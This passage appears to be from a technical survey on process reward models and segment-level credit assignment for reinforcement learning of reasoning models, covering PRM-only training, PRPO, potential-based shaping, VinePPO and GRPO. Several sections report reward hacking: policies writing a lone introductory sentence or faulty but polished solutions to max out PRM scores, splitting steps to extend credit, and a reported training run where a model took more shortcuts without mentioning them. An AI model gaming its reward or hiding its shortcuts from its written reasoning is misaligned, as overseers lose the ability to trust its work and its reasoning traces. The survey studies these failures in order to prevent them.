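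These labels don't determine how much a correction should count in a trace's favour. He et al. found that about 68 per cent of the reflections in their traces did not lead to the right answer. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when revisions occur in 6,000 AIME traces from Qwen3-8B. An early, isolated repair was often compatible with correct reasoning, but wrong traces more often had serious revisions that persisted and clustered late. Stopping traces based on these clusters, using only the text written so far, worked better than a fixed length limit at early and intermediate points. A scorer that judges each correction on its own would miss this pattern, because the fifth retraction in a row may be as valid a step as the first.

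## Using segment scores to train a model

Best-of-N and guided search choose among texts the policy already generates without changing the policy, so a scorer that overrates some rare kind of text does little damage. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to make high-scoring text more likely, so the policy generates more of whatever the scorer overrates.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1.0, and all the others score 0.5. Best-of-16 picks the worthless kind only if one turns up among the 16 samples, which happens 0.16 per cent of the time. In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β is the weight of that penalty, the policy that does best on score and penalty together satisfies

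    new probability of y  ∝  (old probability of y) × e^(score(y)/β)

With β = 0.05, the odds of the worthless kind rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and it makes up 69 per cent of the output. Real training may stop before this point, but every update moves the policy towards it. A scorer used in training must therefore accurately score text that the policy doesn't write yet, and no test on a fixed set of solutions can check whether it does.

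### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a PRM. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains why in a supplementary section on unsuccessful attempts:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
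- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the PRM to keep up costs compute and complicates the training.

In the same passage, DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at reranking responses and can help guided search, but concludes that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek gives no measurements and adds that these failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It also tried tree search guided by a value model, a network that estimates how promising a partial solution is. The search helped at test time, but DeepSeek could not get the policy and the value model to keep improving each other.

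For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used rules instead. A program compares the final answer with the key or runs the code against tests, and another rule checks the format. The training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It samples a group of responses to the same question, 16 in this case, and gives response i, with reward r_i, the advantage

    A_i = (r_i - mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

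Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a response with a negative one. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets -0.58. The -0.58 applies to the whole wrong response, including any sound steps at the start. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the policy gets no training signal from the question. Process rewards are meant to fix both problems.

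Even so, answer checks and format rules alone raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, a version trained purely by reinforcement learning, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also let the policy move far from its starting point. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy had a weight β of only 0.001, and the latest policy became the new reference every 400 steps. Little would have stopped the policy from exploiting a flaw in a learned scorer. DeepSeek did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

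### Process rewards that taught nothing

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) tested many process rewards on two artificial tasks. In one, the policy works out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. In about half the problems, the researchers broke the chain, so the right response was to say that no answer follows.

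They cut the reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step tags. The rewards came from a language model acting as judge, entropy-based measures, and a rule that matched intermediate values. They also tried several ways of dividing process and outcome rewards between the reasoning and the answer. None of this gave a useful learning signal on either task for any of three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

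The paper gives no figures for these attempts, and none of the rewards came from a trained PRM. Ordinary GRPO also failed on the price task, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. The chains had 5 to 14 links, so the models may have written too little correct reasoning for any reward to reinforce. That would explain why even the rule for intermediate values, which should make few mistakes about validity, failed. Adding a correct solution to each group of samples worked, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the price task from 50.0 to 99.3 per cent.

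### Training on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy wrote only an introductory sentence. A PRM trained to find wrong steps gives such a sentence a high score because it contains no error.

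The Skywork-trained policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. The researchers rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of its gain in score came from style. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounts for about 43 per cent of the gain. The rest can't be attributed to better mathematics either, because accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

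A policy this small solves almost no AIME problems even before this training, and the paper reports no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so the low accuracy is weak evidence that PRM rewards damaged the policy. The near-perfect scores for worthless text are much stronger evidence against using these PRMs as the only reward.

*PRPO* reports a similar failure in a stronger policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When the model was trained on PRM scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. The paper hypothesizes that the cause is the practice of subtracting an average from each score. Suppose that after this subtraction, the first four segments get -0.3 each and the fifth gets +1.0. The first four total -1.2, which outweighs the later gain, so training would make the policy less likely to reach the fifth segment.

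### Rewarding the part before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to locate the first wrong step in responses with a wrong answer. Of 3,000 such responses, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and this good prefix made up 34 per cent of the steps on average.

The good prefixes also seemed worth keeping. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the good prefix of a failed attempt. However, each prefix got 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts, and the policy might also have succeeded with that many attempts from scratch.

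Their method gives each token a credit and subtracts the group's average:

    correct response:               1 for every token
    wrong response, good prefix:    0.5 for every token
    wrong response, the rest:       0
    advantage = credit - average credit in the group

Suppose the good prefix covers 34 per cent of every wrong response. If half the group is correct, the average credit is 0.585, so a good prefix gets -0.085 and the text after it gets -0.585. If the whole group is wrong, the average is 0.17, so the prefix gets +0.33 and the text after it gets -0.17. The policy can therefore learn even from questions it always fails. For a model that had already been instruction-tuned, the team also raised negative values for the good prefix to zero.

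The PRM was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and any step it scored below 0.8 counted as wrong. A program found the steps by looking for the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, which the prompt told the policy to write. The policy soon began to write many more, shorter steps. Extra steps could inflate an average score in the static tests described earlier, and here they extend the good prefix. Suppose a step starts at token 300 and its mistake comes at token 380. If the policy writes it as one step, the whole step counts as wrong and credit stops at token 300. If the policy splits it into small steps, credit continues to token 380, which reinforces the splitting.

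The fix is to withhold credit from the end of the good prefix, for as many tokens as the question contains. For a question of 100 tokens, the credit in the example stops at token 280, before the splitting begins. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but it can't remove the incentive entirely. If the mistake came at token 480, the credit would stop at 380 and still cover 80 tokens of split steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the step labels.

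The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics test sets, in per cent.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer check and average PRM score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Partial reward for the share of steps before the first error | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Good prefix, shortened | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The method gains 1.4 to 1.9 points over the answer check and takes about 10 per cent more time per training step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the average gain comes from a single competition set, on which accuracy rose from 5.4 to 12.9 per cent. The share of AIME problems that the policy solved at least once in 128 attempts also rose, by 2.5 to 6.6 points. This fits the idea that not penalising good openings preserves alternative approaches.

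The design avoids some of the problems with self-correction. If a policy writes "12 × 8 = 86", corrects it and reaches the right answer, the PRM is not used and every token gets full credit. But if the policy makes another mistake later and reaches a wrong answer, the correction gets no credit because it comes after the first error.

### Combining the PRM score with the outcome

*PRPO* keeps the score of every segment and shifts all of a response's scores up or down according to its outcome. For token t in a segment with PRM score s,

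    advantage = (s - 0.5)/0.289 + (R - average R in the group)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty on long responses. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

| Reward | 1.5B policy, MATH | 7B policy, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Answer check and average PRM score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
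| PURE, which relies on the lowest step score | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| PRPO and average PRM score | 66.0 | 70.6 |

PRPO beats adding the average PRM score by two problems out of 500 for the smaller policy and five for the larger. Adding the average helped here, as it did in the experiments by Zou and colleagues, but it hurt all three models in *Save the Good Prefix*. The effect of adding the average evidently depends on the policy and the training data.

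Segment scores can outweigh the outcome in this formula. In a group with half its answers correct, a wrong response whose segments all score 0.95 gets 1.56 - 1 = +0.56, so training makes it more likely. A correct response whose segments all score 0.1 gets -0.38.

Training was also very sensitive to where the cuts fell. The smaller policy scored 49.8 per cent on MATH before training. After training, it scored 64.4 per cent with cuts at the five highest entropy peaks, 29.8 per cent with segments of equal length, and 2.4 per cent with random cuts. The researchers think a badly cut segment mixes right and wrong reasoning, so any reward for it reinforces some errors or suppresses some sound steps. That could explain a weaker result, but a fall to 2.4 per cent means that training broke down. Another variant, which computed the average and spread from the current samples instead of using fixed constants,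 collapsed to nearly zero after its sixth epoch. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to the cuts and how much to chance. The experiment did not test cuts at line breaks or sentence ends, so it doesn't show that entropy peaks are better than those.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, stop wrong answers from gaining as a group. Write A_i for the advantage from the answer check, S_i for a response's overall PRM score and λ for the weight of the PRM:

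    correct answer:   A_i + λ S_i
    wrong answer:     A_i + λ (S_i - average S of the group's wrong answers)

In one example, the policy has to maximise an expression in four variables. Its solution starts from the assumption that all four are equal, proceeds smoothly from there and reaches the wrong answer. The PRM score is 0.736, but the wrong answers in that group average 0.643, so only the difference of 0.093 counts in training.

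This centring reduces noise, but it also removes a push towards wrong answers that comes from giving every wrong answer an equal bonus. The paper describes centring as leaving the average update unchanged, but the identity behind that claim holds for an average over all responses, not over the wrong ones alone.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way, with 8 samples per question, solved 74.9 per cent of 500 MATH problems. A policy trained only on outcome rewards, with 16 samples, solved 69.7 per cent. On problems from the AMC 2023 competition, they solved 59.0 and 52.0 per cent. Centring may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also gives correct answers a bonus. On AIME 2024, a version without centring did equally well.

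The overall PRM score averages step scores in windows of three and lowers a window's score if its step scores vary. This could cause problems with longer reasoning, because a mistake followed by a quick correction makes the scores vary. For example, three steps scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 count as 0.42 instead of their mean of 0.67.

### Potential-based shaping

Under both of these formulas, a high PRM score can still outweigh a wrong answer. Potential-based shaping rules this out for the total reward. A potential Φ is any function that gives each prefix a number, and a PRM's score can serve as one. The shaped reward for segment t is

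    r'_t = R_t + γ Φ(c_t) - Φ(c_(t-1))

where c_t is the prefix after segment t and R_t the original reward, which is zero until the answer. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The potential of the finished trace must be zero. With γ = 1 the sum telescopes, as progress did:

    r'_1 + r'_2 + ... + r'_T = R_T - Φ(c_0)

Φ(c_0) depends only on the problem, so every trace for that problem loses the same amount of reward. The highest-reward trace and the best policy therefore stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, gives a short version of the proof. The result also holds for γ below 1 if the shaping uses the same discount as the reward, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies.

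The potential doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that it can also change during training, so a developer could keep updating the PRM. Suppose a very bad PRM scores the cookie problem 0.5 and the prefix ending in "8 dozen" 0.6. It then gives 0.2 if the trace continues with the correct product (96) and 0.95 if it continues with the wrong one (86).

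| Segment | Trace with 96 | Trace with 86 |
|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| The product | -0.40 | +0.35 |
| The final answer | 1 - 0.20 = +0.80 | 0 - 0.95 = -0.95 |
| Total | +0.50 | -0.50 |

The correct trace still earns 1 more than the incorrect one, as it would without the PRM, because the policy loses the undeserved 0.95 at the end. If the developer used the PRM's score for the finished trace instead of zero, the policy would keep that score and could earn reward by inflating it.

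Bonuses without this form lack that protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at each step can favour longer attempts, and even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempt scores highest.

The theorem is about the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Shaping can also have no effect in GRPO, which gives each response a single advantage computed from its total reward. Shaping lowers every total in the group by the same Φ(c_0), and subtracting the group's average cancels this change. The PRM therefore affects training only if the algorithm credits each segment separately. If a segment's credit is the sum of the shaped rewards from that segment onwards, it equals R_T - Φ(c_(t-1)), so training compares the outcome with the PRM's score before that segment. If a segment's credit is only its own shaped reward, "12 × 8 = 86" keeps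 its +0.35, and the theorem no longer guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy. *TACO*, which uses GRPO, accordingly treats the theorem as an argument for its reward's form and not as a guarantee.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) similarly uses the theory to describe good credit assignment. The ideal potential rises along valid steps, drops sharply at the first error and stays flat afterwards. *Save the Good Prefix* assigns credit in roughly that pattern, although its rewards don't cancel.

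In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method to make the PRM's contribution cancel. They subtract a trace's average PRM reward from the reward of each line, so the adjusted rewards add up to zero. They tested this on the same 84,000 MMLU-Pro traces that Lee and colleagues used, where each line is labeled 1 or -1.

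Before the correction, 52.2 per cent of the traces had correct answers, but only 7.4 per cent were both correct and highest in total reward for their question. Another 3.2 per cent had the highest total but were wrong. Many of the remaining correct traces probably scored below longer correct ones, which had more lines that could be rewarded. After the correction, every correct trace necessarily tied for the highest total, because only the outcome is left in the total. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrected rewards help one learn.

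### How the safeguards compare

| Reward | Where the PRM counts | When a wrong response can still gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| PRM score alone | everywhere | whenever the PRM overrates it |
| Good prefix | before the first error in wrong responses | when the PRM misses the error or places it too late |
| PRPO | every segment | when high segment scores outweigh the wrong answer |
| Centred scores | every response | when it scores above the group's other wrong answers |
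| Potential-based shaping | individual segments | never in total reward |

The methods with the best training results have the weakest guarantees. A theorem supports shaping, but the only test of it with PRM labels involved no training. Of the other methods, the good-prefix method uses the PRM for the narrowest task, and benchmarks with human labels exist for that task. It is therefore the easiest to check before training, although the policy still exploited the step labels.

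These gains don't contradict DeepSeek's account, because they come from policies of at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with fairly short solutions. The solutions were typically 12 to 18 steps long in the experiments with centred scores and at most 2,048 tokens in those with PRPO, whereas DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536, over 10,400 training steps. All the safeguards in the table also rely on an answer check, so they don't help with open-ended tasks, where no automatic check is available and a reliable score for the reasoning would be most valuable.

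### Penalties that change what the trace reveals

When step scores are used in training, a low score penalises the model's written reasoning, and the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by writing fewer of them down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

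That run penalized shortcuts, not wrong steps, and none of the PRM experiments above measured whether policies learn to leave their errors out of the trace. The risk is greatest when the PRM's score is a large part of the reward, because the policy can then earn more reward by making its trace look cleaner, even if its answers don't improve. To limit interference with R1's reasoning, DeepSeek had its helpfulness reward model score only the final summary, but its safety reward model also scored the reasoning.

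## Scoring segments by continuing from them

A developer who can afford rollouts can measure success probability directly and do without an external scorer, meaning a separately trained model that scores the policy's text. Each segment's score is then its progress from one boundary to the next:

1. Take a finished trace and choose its boundaries.
2. At each boundary, give the policy the problem and the text so far, and sample K continuations to a final answer.
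3. Check the answers. The share that are correct estimates the success probability at that boundary.
4. Estimate the starting value with K attempts from the problem alone. For the end of the trace, use its actual result, 1 or 0.
5. Subtract each boundary's estimate from the next one.

In the cookie problem, suppose six of eight rollouts succeed from "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies", and three of eight succeed after the policy adds "12 × 8 = 86 cookies". The added segment scores 3/8 - 6/8 = -0.375.

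Awkward cuts do less harm here than with a PRM. A PRM had no training target after "12 × 8 = 9", but the policy only has to write the next digit, so the rollouts still give a meaningful score. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets boundaries fall anywhere. In one of its examples, a boundary separates a dollar sign from the number 600, which is the wrong number for that calculation, so the mistake comes at the start of a new segment. A bad cut can still waste rollouts on a stretch where nothing changes, or hide a mistake by putting its correction in the same segment.

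### Noise and cost

The estimate at a boundary with success probability q has a standard error of sqrt(q(1 - q)/K). A segment's score is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The table assumes a success probability near 0.5, where the noise is greatest, a trace with 20 boundaries, and continuations of 4,000 tokens.

| Rollouts per boundary | Standard error at one boundary | Standard error of a segment's score | Tokens per trace |
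|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 640,000 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.1 million |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 16 million |

With eight rollouts, a segment that raises the success probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a negative score 25 per cent of the time and a score of zero another 18 per cent. Even with 64 rollouts, the gain is only slightly larger than the standard error. It takes 200 rollouts to reduce the standard error to half the gain.

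If the boundaries are evenly spaced and continuations average 4,000 tokens, the trace is about 8,000 tokens long, so even the row with the fewest tokens requires generating 80 times as much text as the trace itself. Reasoning models often write longer traces. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, reports an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025. At that length, eight rollouts from each of 20 boundaries would take about 1.8 million tokens per trace.

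Errors in neighbouring scores are also linked, because each boundary ends one segment and starts the next. If the estimate at a boundary is 0.3 too low, the score for the segment before it will be 0.3 too low and the score for the segment after it 0.3 too high. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) shows a solution in which two routine steps of adding fractions score -0.3 and +0.4, although neither is wrong or insightful. One low estimate at the boundary between them would produce this pattern, but the policy may also actually have been more likely to make a mistake at that point.

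*GraphPO* (2026) reduces the noise by pooling rollouts from prefixes that have reached the same point in the reasoning by different routes. Pooling helps only if the prefixes have similar success probabilities.

Small numerical differences can also change a score. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimated the effect of replacing single tokens where the policy's uncertainty was high, then repeated the measurement with identical requests and random seeds. Because rounding depends on how the processor groups its calculations, 9 to 23 per cent of the estimates that were not zero every time changed sign or moved to or from zero. Feeding the prefix in as a new prompt, which is the usual practice, raised this rate by another 14 to 28 percentage points. These changes roughly cancel in an average, but they make it unreliable to identify individual tokens as decisive. Software that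 fixes the order of the calculations eliminated the changes, but an estimate from four rollouts is still noisy even when it can be repeated exactly.

### VinePPO

Noise matters less in training than in judging one trace, because a training run averages over many thousands of segments. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this in VinePPO, a variant of PPO. Ordinary PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the expected reward at each token. VinePPO instead estimates the expected reward from nine rollouts at each step boundary and gives every token in a step the same score. It splits GSM8K solutions at line breaks, and MATH solutions at line breaks and at punctuation outside formulas. The policy doesn't train on the text of the rollouts.

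Kazemnejad and colleagues tested policies with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO reached higher accuracy on both datasets than PPO, GRPO and RLOO, which like GRPO uses only the outcome of each response. The lead was larger on MATH, the harder set. Each training step took longer than in PPO, 380 seconds instead of 80 for the smaller policy and 583 instead of 312 for the larger. VinePPO nevertheless matched PPO's best MATH accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller policy and two thirds with the larger, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer steps. (For the smaller policy, the step counts and step times imply a saving of about half, not two thirds.)

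Accuracy rose as the number of rollouts per boundary increased from one to three to nine, but even one worked reasonably well. The estimate is unbiased for any number of rollouts, so the average update points in the right direction however noisy each score is. A value network, however, can make the same error every time, and such errors do not average out.

To compare the two kinds of error, the team ran 256 rollouts from each boundary as a reference. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70 to 90 per cent of the time, while the value network's accuracy rose gradually to 65 per cent. But an estimate from nine rollouts can't fall within 0.05 of 0.5, since the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore depends on boundaries where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In a harder test, each method had to identify which of five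 possible next steps had the highest success probability. The value network stayed near chance for most of training, and VinePPO did much better throughout.

Rollout scores do not always beat outcome-only training. Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, ran eight rollouts from each token position and compared each prefix with the prefixes of other responses in its group. The scores of early tokens often had the wrong sign, and training on these scores did consistently worse than ordinary GRPO. Near the start of a trace, every prefix's success probability is about the policy's average on that problem, so the differences within a group are mostly noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes that noise as large as a real signal. VinePPO normalises its scores over the whole batch instead, which may be why it avoids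 the problem.

Teng and colleagues respond by scoring only one boundary per problem, placed at random between a sixth and a half of the usual response length. They also train on the continuations, so the rollouts add no extra compute. Their method beat the strongest alternative by a relative 3.9 per cent with one policy and 6.2 per cent with another. The method repeats the problem after the boundary so that the policy can ignore a bad opening. The score therefore measures how useful the segment is as a hint.

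### Segment Policy Optimization

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing fewer boundaries. They assume that the success probability changes mainly where the policy is unsure, so they count only the tokens it gave a probability below 0.9 and cut after every fifth one. They run nine rollouts from each boundary. During training, they apply a segment's score only to its low-probability tokens, a technique they call a probability mask.

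This version, SPO-chain, reached 56.7 per cent on GSM8K with a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, compared with 45.7 per cent for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and took less time to generate its samples. Two further runs measured how much of the gain over GRPO came from the segment scores.

| Tokens trained | One score per response (GRPO) | Segment scores from rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.7 | 55.0 |
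| Only low-probability tokens | 53.6 | 56.7 |

Segment scores add 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. The mask needs no rollouts, so a developer should try it first.

Cutting after every second low-probability token was only slightly better than cutting after every fifth, while cutting after every hundredth was much worse. Cutting at low-probability tokens also worked better than cutting at line breaks or into segments of equal length. Rollouts from a poorly placed boundary are valid, but they may show no change since the previous boundary.

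For longer traces, Guo and colleagues use a tree, SPO-tree. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 216 complete responses per question. A segment's value is the average result of the responses that pass through it, and its score is that value minus the average value of the segments that branch from the same point. If every response runs to 4,000 tokens, the tree takes about 630,000 tokens, roughly as many as scoring a single trace with eight rollouts at 20 boundaries. But the tree scores 258 segments, and the policy can train on every one with a nonzero score.

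The tree also provides the most samples for the segments whose outcomes are least certain. Each opening's value is estimated from 36 responses, although these share six middle segments and so provide less information than 36 independent rollouts would. Each final segment's value comes from one response, whose result is already known.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. These are the percentages of 500 MATH problems solved under different limits at test time:

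| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the length limit is high enough for the model to finish. On AIME 2024, the two methods tied at the two higher limits. The model seems to have learned from segment scores to reach its answers sooner, as Guo and colleagues suggest, more than to solve new problems. Reaching answers sooner is useful, but part of the gain may again come from the mask, which the GRPO run did not use.

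### Forcing an early answer

Rollouts use far fewer tokens if the policy has to answer immediately. In *Beyond Imitation*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026) cut traces at words such as "wait", "actually" and "alternatively", with at least three sentences between cuts. At each boundary they close the reasoning, prompt the policy for a final answer based on what it has written so far, and sample eight continuations of at most 300 tokens. Twenty boundaries then take at most 48,000 tokens instead of 640,000.

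When the policy is forced to answer immediately, the score measures its chance of answering correctly without further work. After "12 × 8 = 86", the policy has little room to correct the mistake, so the score falls further than the true success probability. A sound plan that is only half carried out also scores low. Cutting a trace mid-sentence is riskier too, because the instruction to answer appears before the policy can finish the sentence.

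Yang and colleagues use the scores to check a teacher model's training signal, rather than as rewards. They train a small student model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher's token probabilities supply the training signal. If one segment makes more progress than another but the teacher disagrees with it more, their method treats the teacher's signal as unreliable. It drops the signal for up to 30 per cent of a response's segments.

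Neighbouring segments whose scores have the same sign are first merged to reduce noise. A merged segment's score is the estimated success probability at its end minus the estimate at its start, so errors at the boundaries in between cancel. But the noisy scores also determine where the merged segments begin and end. Even if the true success probability never changed, the estimates would rise and fall, and the merged segments would run between their peaks and troughs. The merged scores therefore tend to exaggerate both gains and losses.

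Merging was still essential in practice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, average accuracy over four attempts per problem was:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 28.3 | 22.5 | 46.9 |
| Filtered, without merging | 17.5 | 11.7 | 47.8 |
| Filtered, with merging | 32.5 | 25.8 | 46.9 |

On AIME, filtering by the unmerged scores was much worse than not filtering. The full method beat ordinary distillation there by nine correct attempts out of 240, and with a second student its average gain across all three tests was only 0.4 points. The experiments include no run trained on outcomes alone, so they don't show whether these scores work better than outcomes.

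### Segment scores already present in GRPO

*ForkGRPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, points out that sampling a larger number of complete responses makes GRPO's shared score more accurate but can't make it fit segments that contributed different amounts. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO nevertheless scores segments separately whenever some responses in a group begin with the same tokens.

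Suppose n responses share an opening. At each token of that opening, all n have the same text behind them and the same next token, so they all adjust the same probability. Only the sum of their advantages matters. With r_i for a response's reward, and m and s for the group's mean and standard deviation, that sum is

    Σ (r_i - m)/s = n × (average reward of the n responses - m)/s

Training would make the same update if the opening had its own score, equal to the average reward of the n responses that continue from it. That average is a rollout estimate. The same argument applies wherever a smaller set of responses shares a longer prefix. The proof assumes one policy update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group.

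For example, if three of six solutions to the cookie problem are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has -1. Three of the six open with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", and one of those is correct, so the shared opening gets a total of 1 - 1 - 1 = -1. This matches the formula, which gives 3 × (1/3 - 1/2)/0.5 = -1.

In an experiment with groups of six responses, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap between responses. However, a group can count as overlapping when two responses share only their first few words. The overlap grew during training as the responses became more alike, but the text after the last shared token is still scored only by its own response's outcome. GRPO's built-in scores therefore can't separate good segments from bad ones late in a long trace.

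Sullivan and Koller also consider the factor n a flaw. A shared opening with a positive score gets n times the push, so the policy explores fewer alternatives. In the cookie example, the opening has a negative score, so training makes it less likely even though one correct solution begins with it. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. This reduces the push against the opening from -1 to -1/3, and they acknowledge that it does not eliminate this part of the problem.

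Whether the factor is a flaw is debatable. The average update follows the policy's expected reward because each token counts as often as it occurs. An opening that fails more often than the alternatives should become less likely, unless the policy is about to learn how to continue it better. Sullivan and Koller built an artificial task with such an opening, where the best of 16 paths shares its first move with heavily penalised ones. In one setting, GRPO ended up never taking the best path, while λ-GRPO took it 75 per cent of the time.

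On five mathematics test sets, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.4 per cent after training with GRPO and 55.8 per cent with λ-GRPO, when neither used a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the penalty, the averages were 53.9 and 57.4 per cent. The model scored 51.8 per cent before training, so GRPO without the penalty made it worse. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, switching from GRPO to λ-GRPO raised the average from 8.4 to 10.0 per cent in one setting and lowered it from 10.0 to 9.7 per cent in the other. On average, λ-GRPO reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps as GRPO, with almost no extra computation.

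### Limits of scores based on answers

All these methods need an automatic check of the final answer. They suit training on problems with an answer key, but they can't guide a search on a problem whose answer nobody knows. The exceptions are code with tests and proofs that a program can verify, because these can be checked without a known solution. Rollouts also give no useful signal on a problem the policy never solves, because every boundary scores zero.

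The scores are specific to one policy and one sampling method. Zhang stresses that a different continuation policy, length limit or answer check defines a different quantity. Scores also go out of date as training changes the policy, so VinePPO has to run new rollouts throughout training.

A flawed segment that leads to the right answer gets rewarded. Suppose the policy writes "12 × 8 = 98 cookies", then "98 / 16 = 6.125, so 6 each". If the policy rounds this way in nearly every rollout, the wrong product receives almost no penalty, and the rounding may receive a small positive score. More rollouts would only make the estimates of these scores more precise.

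## Scoring segments by the policy's own probabilities

Rollouts take a lot of compute because the policy has to generate a whole continuation each time, and they are noisy because each one counts only as right or wrong. If the developer knows the correct answer, they can use less compute by appending it to the prefix and reading the probability the policy assigns to it, without generating any text. With 20 boundaries and a five-token answer, this means processing about 100 tokens beyond the trace itself, provided the software reuses its computations for the shared text. Eight rollouts per boundary took 640,000 tokens in the earlier example.

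Write a for the known answer, |a| for its length in tokens, and c_t for the prefix after segment t, so that c_0 is the problem alone:

    ℓ_t = (1/|a|) log P(a | c_t)
    score of segment t = ℓ_t - ℓ_(t-1)

Suppose the answer to the cookie problem, 6, is a single token. The policy gives it a probability of 0.05 from the problem alone, then 0.06, 0.40 and 0.38 after three segments:

| Segment | Probability of "6" afterwards | Gain in log-probability | Gain over the best so far |
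|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies." | 0.06 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| "12 × 8 = 96 cookies." | 0.40 | +1.90 | +1.90 |
| "96 is an even number." | 0.38 | -0.05 | 0 |

The gains in the third column add up to log(0.38/0.05) = 2.03. The sum telescopes, as it did for progress, so merging segments doesn't change the total.

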